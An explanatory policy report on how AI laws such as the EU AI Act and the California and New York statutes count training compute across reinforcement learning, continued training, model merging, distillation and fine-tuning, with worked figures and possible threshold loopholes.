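Epoch AI estimates that pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, still fitted that description. Its technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for lengthening the texts the model can handle and 5,000 (about 0.2 per cent of the total) for post-training.

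The first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, raised the share of compute used after pretraining. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI guesses that its reinforcement learning took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. Epoch AI puts the ratio at one fifth for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3.

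The R1-Zero estimate looks too high. DeepSeek's R1 paper, in the version *Nature* published in September 2025, reports that R1-Zero was trained on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. That is roughly 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3. To perform a fifth of V3's pretraining operations in that time, the chips would have had to run close to their peak speed for 8-bit numbers throughout, and reinforcement learning runs far below that speed.

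The highest published ratio is for Grok, made by the American company xAI. A comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says xAI acknowledged spending similar amounts of compute on pretraining and reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining for Grok 4, released in July 2025, and possibly for GPT-5. Both claims are second-hand, and neither commenter specifies whether they are comparing operations or chip time.

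Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed during pretraining and at a much lower percentage during reinforcement learning. If the figures were 25 and 10 per cent, reinforcement learning would perform only 40 per cent as many operations as pretraining in the same chip time. An auditor who estimated operations from chip-hours would therefore need to know how many hours went to each.

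Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Such growth could not last long. One tenfold increase from o1's level would make reinforcement learning compute equal to pretraining compute, roughly what xAI described, and a second would make it ten times as large. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that total training compute has stayed moderate. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations also covers post-training. The statement does not give the ratio of compute between the stages.

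### More capability from the same pretraining

R1-Zero is the clearest example of a model gaining ability while its pretraining stays fixed, because DeepSeek published both the base model and the result. DeepSeek reported that the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 per cent at the start of reinforcement learning to 71 per cent after about 8,000 training steps. Judging by the chip-hours, reinforcement learning added no more than about 4 per cent to the model's operation count.

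Epoch AI describes a similar jump from GPT-4o to o1. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the results. Training accounts for only part of the gain, because o1 also uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o.

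The broadest comparison comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The table gives those figures as Faisal (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, next to the public index scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

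| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024 update of 3.5) | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
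| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Each company measures loss on its own text, so Claude's losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. Within OpenAI's series, GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, GPT-4.5 was more than a year ahead of o3 in pretraining, yet o3 was more capable, scoring 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

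The public index supports this ranking. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4.5 ends at 139, while the range for o3 begins at 144. Some of the evidence from the Claude models is weaker. The gain from 3.5 to 3.6 is small compared with the uncertainty in the public scores, and the range for 3.6 slightly overlaps that for 3.7. Epoch AI also tested 3.7 with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, which the earlier two models could not use, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation when answering.

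Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. The argument concerns a limit on loss rather than compute, and two models with equal loss can have taken very different amounts of computation to pretrain. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 does not show how much reinforcement learning each received, but it does show that a rule counting only pretraining would have missed most of the difference between them. The existing laws also count reinforcement learning, but they count each operation equally, whether it improves the model a lot or hardly at all.

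Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's published losses. They barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The data may be flawed, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for that. The best scores on Epoch AI's public index also rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models appeared at roughly that time, but the timing alone cannot prove that they caused the faster progress.

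Pretraining has since become important again. Cotra and Denain find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. The models of 2023 to 2025 show that capability can rise without better pretraining, but they are a poor guide to how much each stage contributes to the newest models.

### Starting a new version from an old one

A developer that wants a better model can pretrain a new one from random weights, which restarts the count of training operations at zero. It can also continue training an existing model's weights, so the new version starts with everything the old one learned. The question is then whether the operations used to train the old model count toward the new version's total.

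Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could avoid a compute threshold if further training does not count toward a model's total. The developer has a model just below the threshold and wants a stronger one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer continues training the existing model on general text instead. This second run is also below the threshold, but the two runs together exceed it. Pistillo and Villalobos were writing about President Biden's executive order, which did not make clear whether further training counted.

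The later state laws largely close this gap. They count the compute used for later material modifications of an earlier foundation model, so the total carries over from one version to the next. The wording about earlier models would have almost no effect if a developer could call the second run a new "original training run" and report only that run's compute.

The European text has the same effect because it uses the word "cumulative". The Commission's guidelines support this reading by treating anything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Recital 111 limits the count to work done before deployment, which is awkward to apply to a model that its provider updates while it is on the market. If the updated version counts as deployed only when it is released, all the earlier training still comes before deployment.

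A continuing count includes only the training that led to the current weights, so the total depends on which saved copy the developer starts from. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to produce version 1. For version 2, it plans 3 × 10^25 operations of further pretraining. Version 2 is a frontier model in the American states if the developer starts from version 1, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26, but not if it starts from the base model, for a total of 9 × 10^25. Leaving out the reinforcement learning in the latter case is reasonable because it did not shape version 2's weights, but the developer may well have used what it learned from version 1 in planning version 2.

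The word "material" in the state laws could let the same problem arise gradually. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they find a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2 per cent once it reaches 14.4 per cent. If a regulator used the 15 per cent threshold to decide whether each update was material, a developer could start from a model of 8 × 10^25 operations and add two updates of 1.1 × 10^25 each. Neither update would count, although the total would be 1.02 × 10^26. The test works only if the developer adds the updates together before applying it.

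### Enlarging a trained model

Developers can also make a trained model bigger. One method copies whole layers and stacks the copies. Another duplicates some of the numbers that a layer produces and halves the weights that use them, so the larger model initially gives exactly the same outputs as the smaller one. Developers can turn a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying each feed-forward block several times and adding a router. Further training then makes the copies diverge and puts the extra capacity to use.

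The standard formula has to be applied to each phase separately here, because the number of parameters changes partway through. If a developer trains a dense model of 35 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then doubles its size and trains it on another 5 trillion, each phase takes 2.1 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 4.2 × 10^24. An outsider who multiplied the final size by all 15 trillion tokens would get 6.3 × 10^24, which is 50% more than the true total. Counting only the last phase would give half the true total.

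Under the state laws, the enlargement and the training after it are clearly modifications of an earlier foundation model, and "cumulative" also covers both phases. The legal count therefore adds the two phases, but not the compute that the developer saved by starting small. Pistillo and Villalobos put this saving at 20 to 76 per cent and recommend that regulators allow for it. On their figures, a developer could use between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25 operations, all below the American threshold, to match a model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 from scratch. They caution that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. The wide range is another reason not to write a single correction into law.

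### Merging separately trained models

A developer can merge two models with the same architecture by averaging their weights. This usually works only when both models were trained from the same base model, because otherwise weights at the same position in the two networks tend to serve unrelated functions. Averaging two models of DeepSeek-V3's size takes about 2 trillion operations, fewer than the model uses to generate 50 tokens. Merging therefore adds practically nothing to the compute count, so the merged model's total depends on whether the compute used to train the original models is included.

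*Assembly of Experts* describes a merger of this kind, between DeepSeek's R1 and a version of V3 from March 2025. Both come from the same V3 base, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain. Adding the total training compute of the two parents would count that base twice and give at least 6.6 × 10^24 operations. By the same rule, merging four variants of V3 would produce a total above the European threshold without any new training. Counting each operation only once gives the compute for the shared base plus the training each parent received separately.

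Ignoring the parents' separate training would undercount compute and create a loophole. A developer could spend 5 × 10^25 operations on a base model, make three copies and train each for another 2 × 10^25, one on programming, one on mathematics and one on science. The merged model would draw on 1.1 × 10^26 operations of training, but a developer who counted only the base model and one copy's further training would report 7 × 10^25.

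The legal texts fit merged models poorly. The state laws refer to one "original training run" and one earlier foundation model, but a merged model is made directly from several models. The EU's "cumulative amount of computation" fits better because it does not assume a single predecessor, and training the three copies is clearly an activity meant to enhance the final model. However, neither Article 51 nor recital 111 mentions merging. The most consistent reading of both sets of laws is to count every operation that shaped the final weights, once each.

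### Experiments, abandoned runs and the final run

Most of the computing used to develop models does not directly shape the weights of a released one. Before a large run, a company trains many small models to compare designs and data, and it may also train large ones that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of companies' research and development spending on compute goes to the final runs of released models, including their post-training. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took figures for this spending from documents filed before the companies' share listings in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from operation counts, chip speeds and rental prices.

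| Company | R&D spending on compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could narrow only to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent. Z.ai's spending figure covers only the computing it rented for research and development, so its true share may be lower.

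The table also measures spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long, carefully tuned run, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending. If the two shares were equal, attributing all of OpenAI's research compute to its released models would multiply their operation counts by about ten. A model with 10^25 operations in its final run would then reach 10^26, the American threshold.

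A reasonable argument for including experiments is that developers use them to find the methods that make the final run efficient, so counting only the final run understates the compute needed to create the model. Recital 111 could support this view, since a company tests designs to enhance the capabilities of the model it will eventually release.

An experiment usually informs many models, so any division of its operations among them would be arbitrary. Counting experiments would also give different totals to identical models. As Denain and Wu point out, a competitor that learns from a leader's results could reproduce them at a fraction of the original cost. If one company tried twenty designs and published the best, another could train the same model with the same final run and report a much lower count. The main clause of the American definition refers to a model "trained using" a quantity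 of computing power, a phrase that fits the operations that produced the weights better than it fits a research programme.

If a developer abandons a run and deletes the weights, the run resembles any other failed experiment. If the developer uses the weights to start the next run, the abandoned run's operations belong in the count, just as they do for a version chain. In a common intermediate case, a fault spoils the weights, and the developer returns to an earlier saved copy and repeats part of the run. The chips performed the lost operations while training the model, but those operations did not contribute to the final weights. A cluster performing 4 × 10^18 operations per second would lose about 3.5 × 10^23 operations in a day, which is more than the margin by which DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute falls short of the European threshold. The legal texts do not specify whether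 lost operations count. A practical reason to include them is that an auditor working from chip records would find them hard to separate from the rest.

Research compute may be easier to monitor by company than by model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements the company has begun to publish. Such reports cover experiments and failed runs without assigning them to any one model.

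## Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, which makes it cheaper to train and run. Unlike a merged or enlarged model, which takes over another model's weights, the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability without sharing any of its weights. A count that follows weights from one version to the next therefore leaves out the operations used to train the teacher, however many there were.

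### Probabilities, answers and reasoning traces

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining compares the student's probabilities, q, only with the token that actually came next, and the loss is −log q(next token). Distillation compares them with the teacher's full list of probabilities, p:

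Loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v), added up over every token v in the vocabulary

If a text reads "she poured the tea into a cup", ordinary training treats "cup" as the only correct word in that position. A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 60 per cent, "mug" 25 per cent and "piano" almost none, and the student learns from all these probabilities at a single token. To train a student this way, a developer needs the teacher's weights or a service that returns full probabilities, and the two models normally have to divide text into the same tokens. Companies that sell access to a model typically return only its text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so in practice this form of distillation is available mainly to the teacher's own developer and to anyone using an open-weight teacher.

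Meta used a variant of distillation called codistillation for some of its Llama 4 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that the student trains alongside a much larger teacher that is still being trained, so the student trains on as much data as the teacher.

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's written answers. The teacher responds to a large set of prompts, the developer filters the responses, and the student learns to predict them token by token. The developer only needs to be able to send prompts and keep the replies. Epoch AI points out that this is not distillation in the strict sense, but most people now call it that.

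Reasoning traces are answers that include the teacher model's intermediate steps. Training on them lets the student model learn the teacher's method as well as its results, but the developer needs access to those steps. Open-weight reasoning models show them in full, while some companies hide their models' steps or show only a summary.

Training on a teacher's answers overlaps with the wider use of synthetic data. Developers use models to write textbooks and exercises for pretraining, add intermediate steps to mathematics problems, and rewrite poor web pages. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 was about 25 per cent of the pretraining compute, and calls this a relatively extreme case. GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated the data.

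### DeepSeek-R1 and its Qwen students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several smaller models trained on R1's outputs, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training set contained about 800,000 samples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the text of these samples, whereas Epoch AI describes the smaller models as learning from token probabilities.

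For the student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through the samples takes:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

Alibaba reported pretraining Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for a model of this size. The distillation therefore added roughly 0.02 per cent to that total, and even three passes over the data would have added less than 0.1 per cent.

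DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the result from the R1 paper alongside Epoch AI's listed scores for R1 and its students. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests science.

| Model | Active parameters | Operations for one pass of distillation | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
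| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | None | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10^20 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | None | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 3.4 × 10^20 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 3.6 × 10^19 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

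Distillation produced a better model than reinforcement learning did, probably with less computation. If each step of reinforcement learning used 512 attempts of 5,000 tokens, 10,000 steps would take about 6.6 × 10^21 operations, more than eight times as many as one pass of distillation. But R1 could supply good reasoning traces only because DeepSeek had already trained it with reinforcement learning, and the student model's operation count excludes that training.

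The lower rows show that the 1.5-billion-parameter student stays within 14 points of the teacher on MATH but falls 51 points behind on AIME, which is harder.

### Later measurements

Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so training on them takes more compute. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit justifies the extra compute. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same prompts twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other and compared them on 18 benchmarks.

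At equal size, students trained on traces did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 55.4, slightly ahead of a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. At equal training compute, however, students trained on plain answers did better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces while using a fifth of the compute. The gap narrowed as models grew, and on open-ended tasks traces became competitive from about 7 billion parameters. Training on plain answers first and then on traces, with traces making up 25 to 50 per cent of the total, captured most of the benefit.

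A model twice the size can need a fifth of the computation only if pretraining is excluded. A cumulative legal count includes pretraining, which is by far the largest item, and pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as many operations as pretraining a 3-billion-parameter one on the same text. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would therefore prefer the small model and the long traces, whereas the study recommends the opposite for a fixed fine-tuning budget.

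Training a small student only on reasoning traces from one domain can also weaken its general performance. Boizard and colleagues' smallest model scored 8.2 on general open-ended tasks after training on mathematical reasoning alone, compared with 31.8 after training on plain answers to mathematical questions. At 14 billion parameters, the drop was under two points.

According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., Apple, 2025), distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally the better use of the same total compute. The paper derives this from a fitted formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of its training text and the teacher's quality. It also reports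 that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student when the gap between the two is too wide.

Older estimates of the compute saved vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5, and another in which developers derived a small model from Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the compute. They estimate a saving of up to about tenfold, based partly on the assumption that a student one tenth the size of its teacher can be equally capable, which R1's students fit badly.

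### Three costs a rule may count

Epoch AI separates the computation used in distillation into training the student, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the teacher. For example, suppose a developer pretrains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, then trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens to match the teacher's probabilities. Generating the teacher's outputs takes one forward pass per token, or two operations per active parameter.

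| Cost | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating the teacher's outputs | 2 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.46 × 10^26 |

The student model is below both legal thresholds on the first count, above the European threshold on the second, and above the American threshold on the third.

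When the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, generating a token with the teacher takes more operations than training the student on it once. If the developer filters the teacher's answers and keeps one in ten, generation takes ten times as much computation per answer kept.

Under California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws that share its wording, the student's training clearly counts toward the compute total. The laws do not mention the teacher's outputs. If the teacher runs inside the student's training loop, its forward passes arguably count as "computing for the original training run". That reading is weaker if the developer generates and stores the same outputs beforehand, although the arithmetic is identical. Nothing in the wording covers the teacher's own training, because a student with new weights is not a modification of the teacher.

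Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act goes further by listing synthetic data generation, which covers the teacher's written outputs and, on a natural reading, its probabilities. The recital does not mention the teacher's own training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also leaves out the teacher's training in its guidance *Measuring Training Compute*, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025).

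In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower count than the recital's. They would include the forward passes of a fixed teacher that supplies probabilities, but not the teacher's training. They would also exclude the generation of synthetic text, because a developer can store the text and use it to train quite different models, much like human-written text. They acknowledge that recital 111 suggests counting it.

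This distinction is hard to maintain for a teacher model's probabilities. The test is whether an output depends on the current state of the model being trained, and a fixed teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on it. A developer can save them and use them to train several students, just as with written answers.

### The case for counting the teacher

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues that leaving the teacher's training out of the compute count opens a loophole. A company could train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and report only the smaller model's compute, even though much of that model's ability came from training the larger one. The paper proposes counting all the compute a project uses, with an exemption for open resources that already existed.

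Pistillo and Villalobos describe a version in which the company never releases the teacher. Under the American state laws, the company would still be regulated, because training the teacher already makes it a frontier developer. But the student, the model the public would use, would need no transparency report. In Europe, the student would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it individually.

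Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher for a single student is generally a poor use of compute, so a company is unlikely to train one solely to keep a student model below a legal threshold. The loophole is more likely to arise from ordinary business. Large developers already distil their very large models into cheaper ones for daily use, as Meta did with Llama 4, and the cheaper models can fall below a threshold without anybody intending it.

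The main problem with counting the teacher's training compute toward a student's total is that the rule would classify some weak models as frontier models. If R1's training had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, even its 1.5-billion-parameter student would have counted as one. The rule would also count the same operations many times. DeepSeek used one set of samples for all four Qwen students, and R1's training, which Epoch AI estimates at 4 × 10^24 operations, would appear in full in each student's total. This repetition matters less for a threshold, because a regulator classifies each model separately and doesn't need to add the totals.

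Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students would avoid counting it more than once, but it would reward a company for making more students. A teacher trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would add 6 × 10^25 to each of two students, but only 6 × 10^24 to each of twenty. Dividing the compute in proportion to each student's gain would be fairer, but Erben and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to measure how a teacher's training compute translates into better data. They add that even a measured gain in benchmark scores could not be converted reliably into operations.

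A more serious objection is that many students learn from a teacher owned by another company, and such companies rarely publish their models' training compute. The student's developer could not report the teacher's figure, and outside estimates are rough. Epoch AI, for example, calls its estimate of 4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's o1 a speculative guess.

The larger model's owner may not have agreed to the distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. A company that obtained its data against the owner's terms has a reason not to declare the source.

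Some synthetic data cannot be traced to its source. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues doubt that an auditor could reliably find the synthetic part of a dataset, let alone identify the model that generated it. Ordinary web pages now contain machine-generated text too, so a strict rule would treat almost every new model as having an unknown teacher.

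The exemption for existing open resources deals with much of this problem, since developers could use public datasets and open-weight teachers without tracing their history. But a developer could then distil a powerful open-weight model without counting any of its training compute, while a competitor that distilled its own closed model of the same size would have to count all of it. A company might also qualify for the exemption by publishing a synthetic dataset shortly before using it, unless the rule excluded data from the same company or its affiliates.

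The argument for counting the teacher's compute is strongest when one company, or a group of affiliated companies, trains both models, because it has the compute figures, controls both training runs and benefits from both. When someone else owns the teacher or the origin of the data is unknown, no available method gives a total that an auditor could check.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to avoid adding up compute totals. A student could inherit regulated status whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, or the threshold could be ten times lower for distilled models, at 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The lower threshold relies on their estimate that distillation reduces compute tenfold, and would be too strict if the true factor is nearer 2.5. Inherited status needs no such estimate, but it would cover very weak students unless the law also set a minimum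 size.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed a rule of this kind in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. A model also qualified if a developer produced it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model that met the first definition and its compute cost exceeded $5 million.

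The bill based compute cost on average US cloud prices at the start of training. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, roughly the estimate that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations. The clause would have covered student models trained with as little as about a twentieth of the main threshold's compute, while exempting most small ones. It did not require anyone to work out how much of a student's ability came from its teacher.

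Several conditions narrowed it:

- The cost covered only the "final training run". If that meant the distillation run alone, a student like the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would have come nowhere near $5 million, since 7.7 × 10^20 operations cost less than $1,000 at the same price.
- Knowledge distillation meant supervised learning that gives a smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that a student ten points behind its teacher on a science test was not equivalent.
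- The main duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A small company that distilled somebody else's frontier model would usually have had no duties.

The clause therefore mainly addressed large companies making smaller versions of their own models, where the case for counting the teacher's compute is strongest.

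Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, and the agreed amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's summary of the Act for the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of bill S. 8828, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. The new definition of a frontier model keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the dollar tests and the distillation clause. Under the original bill's timetable, the clause would have taken effect 90 days after signature, so it could have been in force for about a week at most.

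The amendment removed the only provision in the three state laws that dealt with distillation directly.

### Keeping up with less compute

The importance of this omission depends on how much distillation can help a company with limited compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether such companies could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considered three ways to close the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leading companies' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. It found training on outputs the most promising, because the other two help rich companies about as much as poor ones.

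There is little evidence on the size of the effect. Distillation from R1 seems to have cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. This difference suggests that single benchmarks are a poor guide. Across a wider range of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall.

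Distillation does not require a large dataset. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 1.9 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2 per cent of the European threshold.

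Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but cannot close it. Leading companies can withhold their best models, student models may do well on familiar benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and broad reasoning ability still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning on the student itself. But even a saving of less than tenfold can change a model's legal status. If distillation cut compute by a factor of four, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations using only 5 × 10^25, which is half the American threshold and five times the European one.

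## Fine-tuning a model that someone else trained

Many companies take a model that another company trained and train it further on their own data, such as contracts, medical notes or customer conversations. They either download an open-weight model or use a fine-tuning service run by the model's owner. Fine-tuning usually adds very few operations to those already used to train the model. A law that places duties on a model's developer therefore needs a rule for when a company that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer.

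### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, the training program can adjust every weight in the model. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, at six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, fine-tuning on one billion tokens takes:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 operations

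This is about 1/15,000 of the pretraining total. Memory is usually the bigger obstacle. For each weight it may change, the training program typically stores the latest correction and two running averages of earlier ones, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights.

Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, avoid most of this storage. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. If a matrix W has d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 16. For an input x, the layer now calculates:

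Output = Wx + BAx

A square matrix with 7,168 rows has 51.4 million weights. An adapter for it with r = 16 has 229,376, less than 0.5 per cent as many, and the program stores corrections only for the adapter's weights.

The saving in operations is much smaller. The forward pass still multiplies by every active weight in W, which takes two operations per weight for each token. The backward pass takes two more to carry the error back through W to the adapters in earlier layers. The program skips only the two operations that would calculate how to change W itself. Training an adapter therefore takes about four operations per active parameter per token instead of six, or 1.5 × 10^20 for the same billion tokens. A company that uses adapters needs far less hardware but still reports about two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning.

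### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act recognises that a company can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it does not specify when the company becomes the new model's provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to the Act's lack of a clear definition of a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a downstream company becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

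A third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the whole model takes 2.2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a company would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach that amount, or about 7.4 trillion with adapters. The fine-tune on one billion tokens would have to be 5,000 times larger.

The Commission chose a relative measure because training on the same new data takes more operations for a larger model, so a fixed threshold could treat two companies differently even if they used the same data. Its draft had set a fixed threshold, which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran put at about 3 × 10^21 operations. A company fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 would have reached that after 14 billion tokens. The final rule's threshold for this model is more than 350 times as high.

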